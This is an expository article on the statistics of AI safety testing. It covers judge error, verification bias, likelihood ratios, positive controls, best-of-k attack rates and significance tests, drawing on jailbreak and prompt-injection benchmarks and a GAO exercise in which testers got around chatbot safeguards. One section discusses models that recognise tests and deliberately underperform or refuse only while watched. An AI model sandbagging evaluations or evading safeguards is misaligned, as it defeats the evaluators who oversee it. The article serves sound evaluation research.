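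Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can reverse their ranking. Fiedler used biology questions with known answers and two judges, both of which separated right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. The shared correction ranked the better model as worse, with high confidence. The remedy is to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model, which at least doubles the labelling work when there are two.

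Such differences also occur in safety tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a failure, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on nearly 5.3 million responses. The gap between the failure rates the judges gave varied by up to 24% between models, even though all four models derived from the same one. For some attacks, the gap reached 25%. Without human labels, these results show that at least one judge was inconsistent, but not which one.

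A defence can also change how often a judge errs. *SARSteer* argues that its measured safety improvement is, if anything, too small, because its judge overstates risk. If the judge's error rates were the same before and after the defence, the measured improvement would be about 15% too small. But if the defence led the model to write refusals that the judge recognizes more easily, some of the measured improvement would come from the judge mislabelling fewer safe responses as harmful.

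### Checking only the marked responses

Testers often have people check only the responses that a judge marked as failures. This is efficient when failures are rare, but it removes false alarms without finding any misses, so it can only lower the measured failure rate. Medical researchers call this problem partial verification, which occurs when only patients who test positive get the reference standard, such as a biopsy. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

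In an invented example, a judge marks 100 of 1,000 responses. People check all 100, and also 90 of the other 900 chosen at random:

| | Judge marked | Judge did not mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Responses people checked | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Real failures they found | 80 | 3 | 83 |
| Estimated real failures in all responses | 80 | 30 | 110 |

If people had checked only the marked responses, the tester would have reported a failure rate of 8%. The better estimate is 11%, higher than the judge's uncorrected 10%.

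The last row uses the method of Begg and Greenes, which scales each group's result up to the whole group. Checking 90 of the 900 unmarked responses turned up three failures, so the estimate for all 900 is about 30. The judge's sensitivity is therefore about 80/110, or 73%, and its false-positive rate is about 20/890, or 2.2%. Pooling the 190 checked responses without scaling would give a sensitivity of 96% and a false-positive rate of 19%, because marked responses are heavily overrepresented among them.

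The same issue affects the leaderboard's 23.6% miss rate. For the two models on which attacks often worked, Timm and colleagues chose 400 responses so that the judge had marked about half as failures. The published counts imply that about 28% of the unmarked responses were also real failures. If the judge marked about half of all responses in the full test, the miss rate would need little correction. If it marked only 20%, the miss rate would be roughly 54% after correction with the Begg-Greenes method.

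The method is unstable when people find few misses. In the invented example, finding two misses instead of three would raise the estimated sensitivity from 73% to 80%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case among the patients who had the reference examination would have lowered it to 70%.

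When people checking a sample of unmarked responses find no missed failures, testers can still use the upper bound for a sample with no failures. If 90 unmarked responses contain none, the miss rate could still be as high as 3.3%, or about 29 missed failures among 900. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, sampled equal numbers of marked and unmarked cases. The people who checked them overturned some of the judge's marks but found no misses, and the paper rightly warns that this doesn't prove there were none.

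### When the experts disagree

All of this assumes that the human labels are correct, but experts disagree too. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two annotators on Timm and colleagues' team labelled the same fifth of the sample and reached a kappa of 0.80, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Given the failure rate in that sample, this means they disagreed on roughly one response in ten. The experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached a kappa of 0.69.

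Timm and colleagues also had reviewers relabel all 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label differed, without seeing either verdict. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 18 of them, which lowered the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. On GPT-5.5, the judge had missed all five responses first labelled as failures, but the reviewers decided that none of the five was a failure. Relabelling just the disagreements can only make a judge look better, because any mistakes shared by the judge and the first labeller go uncorrected.

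After the review, none of the 200 responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two safest models in the sample, counted as a failure. The check therefore could not measure how often the judge misses failures on these models, but it did provide more direct evidence about them because people had read all 200 responses.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that human errors affect the score in the same way as an automated judge's. Suppose annotators catch 95% of real failures and wrongly mark 2% of harmless responses as failures. A model that fails 1% of the time would appear to fail about 3% of the time. Adding more automated judges does not reliably settle whether a response is a failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong according to the human labels.

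Some disagreements come from different definitions of failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a response as harmful if the model tries to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Timm and colleagues require specific, usable guidance, so a willing but vague answer can count as a failure in the first study but not in the second. Human annotators and judge models may also work from different instructions. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), the human annotators had a detailed rubric, examples and training, while the judge models had much less guidance. That difference may explain some of the apparent judge error in such a study, and testers could find out how much by giving the judge the same rubric.

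## Whether the prompt set can tell a safe model from an unsafe one

A prompt set may separate safe models from unsafe ones poorly, even with a perfect judge. Doctors use a likelihood ratio to measure how well a test result separates sick patients from healthy ones. The ratio is the probability of that result in sick patients divided by its probability in healthy patients.

### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

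Suppose a model is either acceptable, with a failure rate of 1%, or unsafe, with a failure rate of 5%. The acceptable model would pass 100 independent prompts 36.6% of the time and the unsafe one 0.59% of the time, so a clean result is about 62 times as likely from the acceptable model. In general, if the acceptable model fails at rate s and the unsafe one at rate u,

likelihood ratio of a clean result = ((1 − s)/(1 − u))^n.

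A person's odds after the test should be their odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now give odds of 62 to 1 that the model is acceptable, a probability of 98%. A sceptic who put the chance of an unsafe model at 90% started with odds of 1 to 9 and should end at about 7 to 1, or 87%.

The same 100 refusals provide almost no evidence when failures are rarer. If an acceptable model fails 0.05% of the time and an unsafe one 0.1%, their chances of refusing all 100 prompts are 95.1% and 90.5%. The likelihood ratio is 1.05, which would raise someone's confidence that the model is acceptable from 50% to 51%.

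Other scores have likelihood ratios too. For failure rates of 1% and 5%, each failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by about 5.2:

| Failures in 100 prompts | Failure rate the result favours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 62 to 1 |
| 1 | 1% | 12 to 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 5% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 4 | 5% | 12 to 1 |
| 5 | 5% | 62 to 1 |

A tester who requires a perfect score would catch 99.4% of the unsafe models but reject 63% of the acceptable ones. If the tester allowed up to two failures, they would catch 88% of the unsafe models and reject 8% of the acceptable ones.

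### How many prompts it takes to change a belief

Kaur runs the calculation backwards, starting from the change in belief that a tester wants and solving for the number of prompts. The comparison is between a model that fails at rate p and one that fails half as often, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most commonly claim. To shift the odds by a factor k, a clean result needs

n = ln k / ln[(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)], or roughly 2 × ln k / p.

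| Failure rate of the worse model | Prompts to shift the odds twofold | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

One hundred refusals fall short of the smallest number in the table. They favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by only 1.7 to 1, although they separate 1% from 5% very well. AdvBench's 520 prompts, if all refused, would favour 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1.

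Kaur compares the harm from the two possible mistakes to decide how large a shift to demand. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, release makes sense once the odds that the model is unsafe fall to 1 to 100. Reaching that point from even odds takes a hundredfold shift. Someone who initially put the chance of an unsafe model at only 10% would need about an elevenfold shift, which takes 478 prompts instead of 915 at a failure rate of 1%. A confident developer could therefore justify a much shorter test than a sceptical regulator would accept, so both the starting odds and the relative harm assigned to each mistake need to be public.

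### Harms too rare for any benchmark

If there is a limit N on how many prompts testers can run, there is also a failure rate below which a clean result cannot shift the odds by the factor k:

lowest useful rate ≈ 2 × ln k / N.

Kaur sets the limit at 100,000 independent prompts and requires only a twofold shift in the odds. The lowest useful failure rate is then about 1.4 in 100,000. At a rate of one in 100,000, a model would have a 37% chance of passing all 100,000 prompts, and a model that failed half as often would have a 61% chance, so a pass would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.65.

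Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, and calls the rates for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "contested and largely unmeasured". Kaur argues that if those rates are below the floor, developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks for those harms and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The floor depends more on the limit on prompts than on the choice of models to compare. Ten times as many prompts would make the floor ten times lower, while comparing the worse model with one that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often, would only halve it. Kaur's limit of 100,000 prompts is a judgement about cost, and computation may well become cheap enough to raise it. Writing a million truly independent prompts would still be difficult, though, and similar prompts raise the floor.

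The floor also depends on the scoring rule. A judge that counted borderline responses as failures would find more failures, which could let a benchmark measure a category of harm again. Kaur considers this the only way to make a category measurable with a fixed set of prompts. But the test would then measure how often the model gives borderline help, and the link between that and serious help would need separate evidence.

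Kaur acknowledges the other limits. The mathematics is elementary, and the failure rates are assumed because few estimates for leading models have been published. The whole argument would need revising if someone found an adaptive attack for which the number of trials needed grew more slowly than 1/p as the failure rate p fell. Comparing only two failure rates is also a simplification. Someone who thinks the true rate could be anywhere between zero and 5% has to average over that whole range.

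### One failure compared with none

Kaur also asks when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure in the same number of prompts. For a model and one that fails half as often, the two are equally strong when the worse model's failure rate is about ln 2 / n. This is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.69% for 100. Kaur's figures for 520 prompts, converted to likelihood ratios, are:

| Failure rate of the worse model | No failures | Exactly one failure |
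|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the safer model | 6.8 to 1 for the safer model |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the safer model | 1.8 to 1 for the safer model |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer model | 1.5 to 1 for the worse model |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the safer model | 1.95 to 1 for the worse model |

Kaur correctly says that, at the top of this range, a clean result outweighs a single failure, but both are evidence for the safer model. If the worse model's failure rate is 1%, it would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure suggests the safer model. A single failure is evidence for the worse model only if that rate is below about 0.27%. Even then, the worse model is at most twice as likely as the safer one to produce exactly one failure.

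### Attacks that work on every model

A large number of prompts is not the only way to get strong evidence. Kaur applies the same formula to any method of attack, replacing the failure rates with the chance that the method succeeds against an unsafe model and the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The gap between these chances is the method's power to discriminate. Some of Kaur's invented examples show how much it matters:

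| Chance of success against an unsafe model | Against an acceptable model | Likelihood ratio after one failed campaign | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

In the first row, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 refusals when the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. In the last row, a failed campaign provides no evidence, because a campaign is equally likely to fail against either kind of model.

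The same reasoning applies to successful attacks. In the first row, an attack is nine times as likely to succeed on an unsafe model as on a safe one, but in the last row it is equally likely to succeed on either, so a success is no evidence that the model is unsafe. DeepSeek R1's 50 failures in 50 may therefore reflect an attack that works on every model. The score would show that R1 is unusually weak only if the same attack often failed on other models. This is why Kaur considers the attack success rate the wrong measure of a test's worth.

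The table shows why five failed campaigns can be strong evidence of safety even though they leave an upper bound of 45%. But the ratio of 59,049 to 1 shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that the five campaigns are independent and that both success rates are known exactly. If the method actually worked on 70% of unsafe models instead of 90%, the ratio would be 243 to 1.

### A model known to be unsafe

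Testers can check whether a prompt set detects unsafe models by running it on a model known to be unsafe, with the same attacks and judge. This model is a positive control, like the sample known to contain a virus that a laboratory tests alongside patients' samples. If the control comes back negative, something went wrong, and the laboratory discards the other results. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build models known to be unsafe, but almost none report how often their tests catch them. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test is weak.

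A few runs on the control are not enough to estimate precisely how often a campaign succeeds against it. If nine of ten runs succeed, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate is about 55% to 99.7%. Suppose the campaign also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models. At the best estimate of 90%, a failed campaign would be nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with one like the control. At 55%, it would be only twice as likely.

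A control model with no safety training is easy to break, so catching it is little evidence that the test would catch a model with one subtle weakness. Relying on such a control is the same mistake as evaluating a cancer test only on patients with advanced tumours. A better control would have the kind of weakness the testers are worried about.

The rate at which a method succeeds against acceptable models is harder to measure, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit when the rate is unknown. If a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and no more than half of acceptable ones, a failed campaign is at least five times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one.

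### Models that recognise a test

A positive control can also mislead if it behaves the same way everywhere while the target system behaves better when it detects a test. Kaur cites research showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. Here the worry is that the target would refuse during the test and comply afterwards, so the method would succeed more often on the control than on the target.

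Repeating the test may not help. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model would recognise this kind of test and refuse every time. The chance of a clean result from an unsafe model is then at least 10%, however many prompts the testers use. An acceptable model has at most a 100% chance of passing, so a clean result can favour "acceptable" over "unsafe" by a likelihood ratio of no more than 10 to 1. In general, if the chance of recognising the test and refusing every time is g, the limit is 1/g. Kaur makes a more abstract version of this argument, in which all the evidence depends on a single decision by the model to behave well during tests.

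The same limit applies if there is a 10% chance that the testers all missed the one technique that works. In either case, a different kind of test would be more informative than further prompts of the same kind.

### Models that refuse everything

A model that refuses everything would also get a perfect refusal score, but Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". Their paper, *XSTest*, tests for needless refusals with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The prompts cover ten types, with 25 of each, including figures of speech, video games and historical events. For contrast, they also wrote 200 harmful prompts by changing as few words as possible in the harmless ones. They labelled all the responses by hand.

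| System (all from 2023) | Harmful prompts answered in full | Harmless prompts refused outright | Harmless prompts partly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with its original standing instructions | 0 of 200 | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, without them | 0 of 200 | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, without safety instructions | 128 of 200 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, with safety instructions | 7 of 200 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
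| GPT-4 | 1 of 200 | 6.4% | 2% |

The models are long out of date, but the table shows why both kinds of prompt are necessary. Both versions of Llama 2 scored perfectly on the harmful prompts, and only the harmless ones showed that the first version refused far more than it needed to. (Meta later removed the standing instructions, partly in response to an early version of this work.) Mistral without safety instructions acts as a positive control. Its 128 failures show that the harmful prompts can expose an unguarded model, but not that they could expose a subtler problem.

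Röttger and colleagues think the models relied too much on particular words. If so, needless refusals are also a sign of a safety risk, because a model that reacts to the word "kill" may miss a dangerous request that avoids it. Still, the two errors are not equally bad, and Röttger and colleagues consider some needless refusals acceptable if the model is much safer on harmful requests.

Neither a refusal rate on XSTest nor a failure rate on AdvBench estimates everyday behaviour. XSTest's harmless prompts were designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so Llama 2, which refused 38% of them, would have refused a far smaller share of ordinary questions. With only 25 prompts of each type, a model that answered all of one type could still refuse up to 11% of similar prompts. Judges also make mistakes on harmless prompts. A simple rule counted one GPT-4 response as a refusal because it began by saying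 sorry about the user's dead hamster. That rule put GPT-4's refusal rate at 13.2%, while the human labels gave 8.4%, including partial refusals.

### Prompt sets that have become too easy

A prompt set also stops separating models when nearly all of them pass. Exam designers call this a ceiling effect, and they analyse it with item response theory, which Stanford AIMS Lab applies to red teaming. The chance that a model resists an attack is

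P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's robustness, b is the strength of the attack, and a is how sharply the attack separates robust models from weak ones. The information that one prompt provides about θ is a² × P × (1 − P). This is greatest when the model resists half the time and close to zero when it nearly always resists. If a model resists each of 100 prompts with a probability of 99%, the whole set provides about as much information as four prompts that it resists half the time.

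Mazeika and colleagues collected the plain requests in HarmBench, which Stanford's database marks as saturated. One of the 81 models in the database got the same verdict on every request, so the analysis could not give it a finite robustness score. A perfect score shows that a model's robustness is above the range the requests can measure, but not how far above. Two models can do equally well on plain requests and still differ greatly under attack, as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did in FAR.AI's tests.

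A saturated set can still identify weak models. If nearly every current model passes a set, a model that fails it deserves a closer look. When the database's analysts fitted a simple version of the formula to 80% of the HarmBench results, it predicted the rest with a score of 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Some of that accuracy comes from differences between requests, but the results clearly contain a pattern.

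Harder prompts make the differences between strong models visible again. But a set of only expert attacks would break all the weaker models, so it couldn't tell them apart. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends a range of difficulty, which avoids both problems but leaves few prompts at each level in a set of 100.

### What one reproduced failure proves

For some harms, the important question is whether a model can be made to help at all. Kaur treats this separately from the failure rate, comparing a model that could produce the harmful output under some method with one that could not under any. If testers reproduce a failure, and their procedure has a 1% chance of reporting one falsely, the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1 in favour of the model being able to produce the output. If they find no failures, the odds barely change however many prompts they used, because the set may not have included a prompt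 that works.

Reproducing a failure mainly guards against errors by the judge, and having an expert check the response is better protection than running the same judge again. A judge that wrongly marks 5% of harmless responses as failures would mark two in a row only 1 time in 400 if its errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a judge that misreads one response is likely to misread a similar one.

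*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes tests of this kind by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO testers covertly tried to get help with planning an attack from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four gave information that could have helped. Each chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the testers got around them each time. GAO checked the information through its own research and expert interviews, and concluded that it was good enough to use.

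These checks make the finding hard to dismiss as a judge's error. It establishes that people could get dangerous help from each of the four products in spring 2026, which is what GAO set out to determine. It is much weaker evidence of how often such attempts succeed. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO tested each chatbot once, and one success in one campaign gives a 95% lower bound of 5% on the success rate against that chatbot.

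The tests also cannot rank the products. All four had the same overall result, and GAO randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, so they did not all face the same task. The results are labeled Platform A to Platform D, without the products' names. Anthropic nevertheless objected to the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

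FedScoop also reports one company's breakdown of the responses to more than 300 of GAO's prompts. The company said about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less harmful than the request. By that count, the failure rate per prompt was close to zero, yet GAO's Kevin Walsh said that the testers "got the nefarious information that we were after". Both accounts can be true because an attacker needs only a few useful responses, or several that look harmless separately but are useful together.

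GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring how much time they saved would require a comparison with people doing the same task without a chatbot. All four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the tests, so the same methods might no longer work.

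## When two scores support a comparison between models

Two failure rates can support a ranking of two models only if they measure the same quantity, on the same kind of system, with the same prompts and comparable judging, and the gap between them is larger than chance would produce. The check for chance comes last because a significance test cannot make rates that measure different quantities comparable.

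### One attempt or many

Suppose a model has a chance p of failing each time an attacker tries a request, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

This is the best-of-k rate, where "best" means best for the attacker, and k is the attempt budget.

| Chance of failure per attempt | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 | Within 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
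| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | practically 100% |

The last column comes from a real study, examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, that compared its new attack with an established one on a version of Llama 2. The new attack succeeded on 89% of prompts and the old one on 31%. But the new attack generated 392 responses per prompt, and an automatic scorer picked the most promising one for the judge. The old attack generated only one response per prompt. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, a success rate of 0.56% per response would have been enough for the new attack to reach 89%.

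Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. If a single response succeeded about 20% of the time, as in their own sampling of Llama 2, the new attack was weaker per response than the old one. A fairer test would have given the old attack 392 tries too, which was feasible because it generated 500 versions of each prompt as it ran.

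Unequal numbers of tries can also make an attack look better than no attack. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per prompt but sent the plain prompts only once, and one version of Llama 2 failed on 31% of those. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain prompts 50 times each, at a high temperature, and the model failed at least once on 83% of them. In the first study, the best jailbreak had scored 88%, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the jailbreaks seem to have done worse than sending the plain prompts repeatedly.

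### Rates at several budgets

Testers can avoid this problem by reporting the failure rate at more than one budget. Anthropic did so in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, using a benchmark of indirect prompt injections that Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | What 1 − (1 − p)^15 predicts |
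|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Anthropic describes Sol as 10 times as likely as Opus 5 to be successfully attacked. This is correct when the attacker has 15 attempts, but for a single attempt the ratio is about 15, based on rounded figures. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts a ratio refers to.

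Anthropic also points out that a single attempt against Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). The two rates measure different things, but the comparison is sound because the extra attempts could only raise Opus 5's rate, which was still lower. In the Llama 2 study, the extra attempts went to the attack with the higher success rate, so they could explain why its rate was higher.

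The last column of the table is too high for all three models because the formula applies to one request or scenario at a time, and scenarios differ in difficulty. If most scenarios are nearly unbreakable and a few are weak, extra attempts mostly break the weak ones again. The error grows with the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Putting 4.7% into the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

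Two of Anthropic's other tests of Opus 5 gave nearly equal success rates per attempt but very different shares of scenarios broken. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each scenario. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on coding tasks and 0.54% on tasks where the model operates a computer's graphical interface. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios (33%), while all the computer-use successes (15, going by the percentages) came from one scenario of 14 (7%).

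### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Running 1,000 attempts on every request is expensive, so testers would like to predict the result from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a method called SABER. It assumes that the success rates of individual requests follow a beta distribution, and it estimates the shape of that distribution from n attempts per request. The most accurate version then predicts the rate within N attempts as

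1 − (1 − rate within n attempts) × (n/N)^α,

where α comes from how the successes were spread over the requests. If attacks broke 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α were 0.4, the method would predict 84% within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. With 100 attempts per request, its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and by 6 points at worst. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^1000 and averages the results, was off by 12.04 points. It goes wrong on requests that the attack never broke in those 100 attempts. If a request's true success rate is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that all 100 attempts fail. The simpler method then predicts that the request will never be broken, although 1,000 attempts would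 almost certainly break it.

With only 40 of the 159 requests, the predictions were still accurate to within 2.9 points on average. But the true attack success rates for all 12 combinations were 72% to 100% within 1,000 attempts, so the results don't show whether SABER would work for a model like Opus 5, where most attacks fail. SABER also treats attempts as independent, so it doesn't account for attackers who learn from each refusal.

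A prediction for a larger budget can matter for a ranking because the order may reverse. Feng and colleagues found one attack that broke fewer requests than another in a single attempt but more within 15. Models can trade places in the same way. In an invented example, model A always fails on 10% of requests and never on the rest, while model B has a 2% chance of failing on any request:

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
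|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 10% | 11.4% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |

Model B is safer than model A against a single attempt but less safe against repeated attempts. Gray Swan's tracker ranks 54 models on chemical and biological misuse by the chance that a single attempt breaks them. The rates therefore all measure the same quantity, but the ranking may not hold against attackers who keep trying.

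### The same kind of system

Two target systems can differ in their filters as well as in their models. In its Safety Index, launched in December 2026, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, with whatever filters those services apply. It runs open models, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines without any outside filter.

Artificial Analysis explains that testing closed models with their filters and open models without them simulates how a motivated actor could engage with each model, and the choice makes sense for that purpose. A criminal who downloads an open model can run it without a filter, but a customer of a closed service can't remove the filter. Adding a filter to the open models would credit them with a protection that the people most likely to misuse them would never install. If anything, the test understates the risk of open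 models, because someone who has the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing.

But Artificial Analysis also wants to help people choose models for their own use. A bank that builds a customer service assistant on an open model would probably add a filter that customers could not remove, so the index may make open models look worse than the systems the bank would run. The index also can't show which developer better trained its model to refuse, since a closed service's score may come from a filter. The setup is therefore suited to studying what a model's release makes possible, but poorly suited to the bank's choice. Counting the filter's refusals separately from the model's would help compare the developers' training, but the bank would still need a test of the open model with a filter.

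Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice for the prompt injection benchmark. It tested Claude models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include some. Any mismatch would therefore have helped the other companies' models, which makes Opus 5's lead over them more credible. The size of the lead is still hard to attribute to the models alone.

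In Anthropic's browser tests, filters decided whether there was any difference to see. Each model faced 129 scenarios with ten attempts per scenario, once without safeguards and once with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. With extended thinking turned on, the results were:

| Model | Scenarios broken without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
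| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

Readers can use the middle column to judge which model resists attacks better, and the last column to choose a product, since Anthropic never runs this product without safeguards. The tie in the last column reflects auto mode as much as the models.

Settings that seem minor can also change a ranking. In the browser test with extended thinking, attacks succeeded on 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 29.7% against Mythos 5, so Opus 4.8 looked slightly worse. Without extended thinking, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 17.8%. In the coding test, turning off extended thinking instead raised the rate for Opus 4.8 from 7% to 17%.

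The kind of task can matter even more. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If one developer published only a coding result and another only a graphical-interface result, the gap between their scores could come entirely from the task.

### The same prompts and comparable judging

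Testers should also give both models the same prompts, since a different mix of easy and hard cases can reverse a ranking. This is harder when an attack adapts to its target, because the final wording then differs between models. Testers can still use the same harmful goals, attack procedure and budget for both.

Comparing two models on identical attacks can still be unfair if the attackers developed those attacks on one of the models. Anthropic marks Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the prompt injection benchmark as not directly comparable because participants in the competition that produced the attacks had targeted Gemini.

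Anthropic's coding test may have a milder form of the same problem. Anthropic trained its automated attacker on an earlier set of models, then ran it on the latest ones. If the earlier set included Opus 4.8, part of the drop from 7.03% of attempts for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5 may reflect attacks that were better suited to the older model. The drop is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

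The judging has to be comparable too, because a judge that makes more mistakes on one model can create or hide a gap between their scores. Anthropic's browser test reduces this risk by having a program check whether the injected instruction had its effect, so nobody has to interpret the model's wording.

### A gap larger than chance

When two models answer the same prompts, the prompts that both refuse or both fail on don't help to distinguish them. The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the prompts on which exactly one model failed.

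Let b be the number of prompts on which only model A failed, and c the number on which only model B failed. If the models were equally likely to fail, each of these b + c prompts would be like a coin toss, with A as likely as B to be the one that failed. The test asks how often fair tosses would come out at least as lopsided as the observed split:

p = 2 × the chance of getting min(b, c) or fewer heads in b + c fair tosses,

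with p capped at 1. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05. (This p is a different quantity from the failure rate, and it is not the probability that the models are equal.)

If A refuses all 100 prompts, any prompt that B fails is one that only B fails. If B fails five, the test's p-value is the probability that five fair coin tosses all land the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 0.0625. If B fails six, it is 0.031.

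| A refuses | B refuses | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 1 |
| 100 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 0.25 |
| 100 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 0.0625 |
| 100 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 0.031 |

If one model scores 100 out of 100, the other must score 94 or lower for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. With 1,000 prompts the threshold would still be six failures, although that would be a much smaller difference in failure rate. The 0.05 level is only a convention, and a score of 95 against 100 is still some evidence that the lower-scoring model is worse.

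When neither score is perfect, we need the results for individual prompts, not just the two totals, to tell whether the difference is significant. Suppose A fails on 10 of 100 prompts and B on 16. If B failed on all of A's 10 and six more, then b (the prompts only A failed) is 0, c (the prompts only B failed) is 6, and p is 0.031, which is significant. If they failed on entirely different prompts, b is 10, c is 16, and p is 0.33, which is far from significant.

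The difference between the models on the prompt injection benchmark may rest on only a few attacks. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once on each model and counted equally, Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% would be two successes and Opus 4.8's 0.5% would be six. Even if both attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 also succeeded against Opus 4.8, the p-value for the other four would still be 0.125. The coding test gives much stronger evidence that Opus 5 is an improvement. Attacks broke 13 of 40 scenarios for Opus 5 and 23 for Opus 4.8, and less than a tenth as many attempts succeeded against Opus 5.

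Like the confidence bounds, the McNemar test assumes that the prompts are independent, so six failures on variants of one template would be weaker evidence than six failures on unrelated prompts.

### Two perfect scores

If both models refuse all 100 prompts, there are no prompts on which only one failed, so the statistical test cannot detect a difference. This does not show that the models are nearly the same. If one had a failure rate of 2% and the other 0.02%, both would still get perfect scores in about 13% of 100-prompt comparisons.

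Showing that two models are nearly equal requires an equivalence test, which medical researchers use to show that, say, a generic drug works like the original. The tester first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The data then have to rule out a larger difference in either direction.

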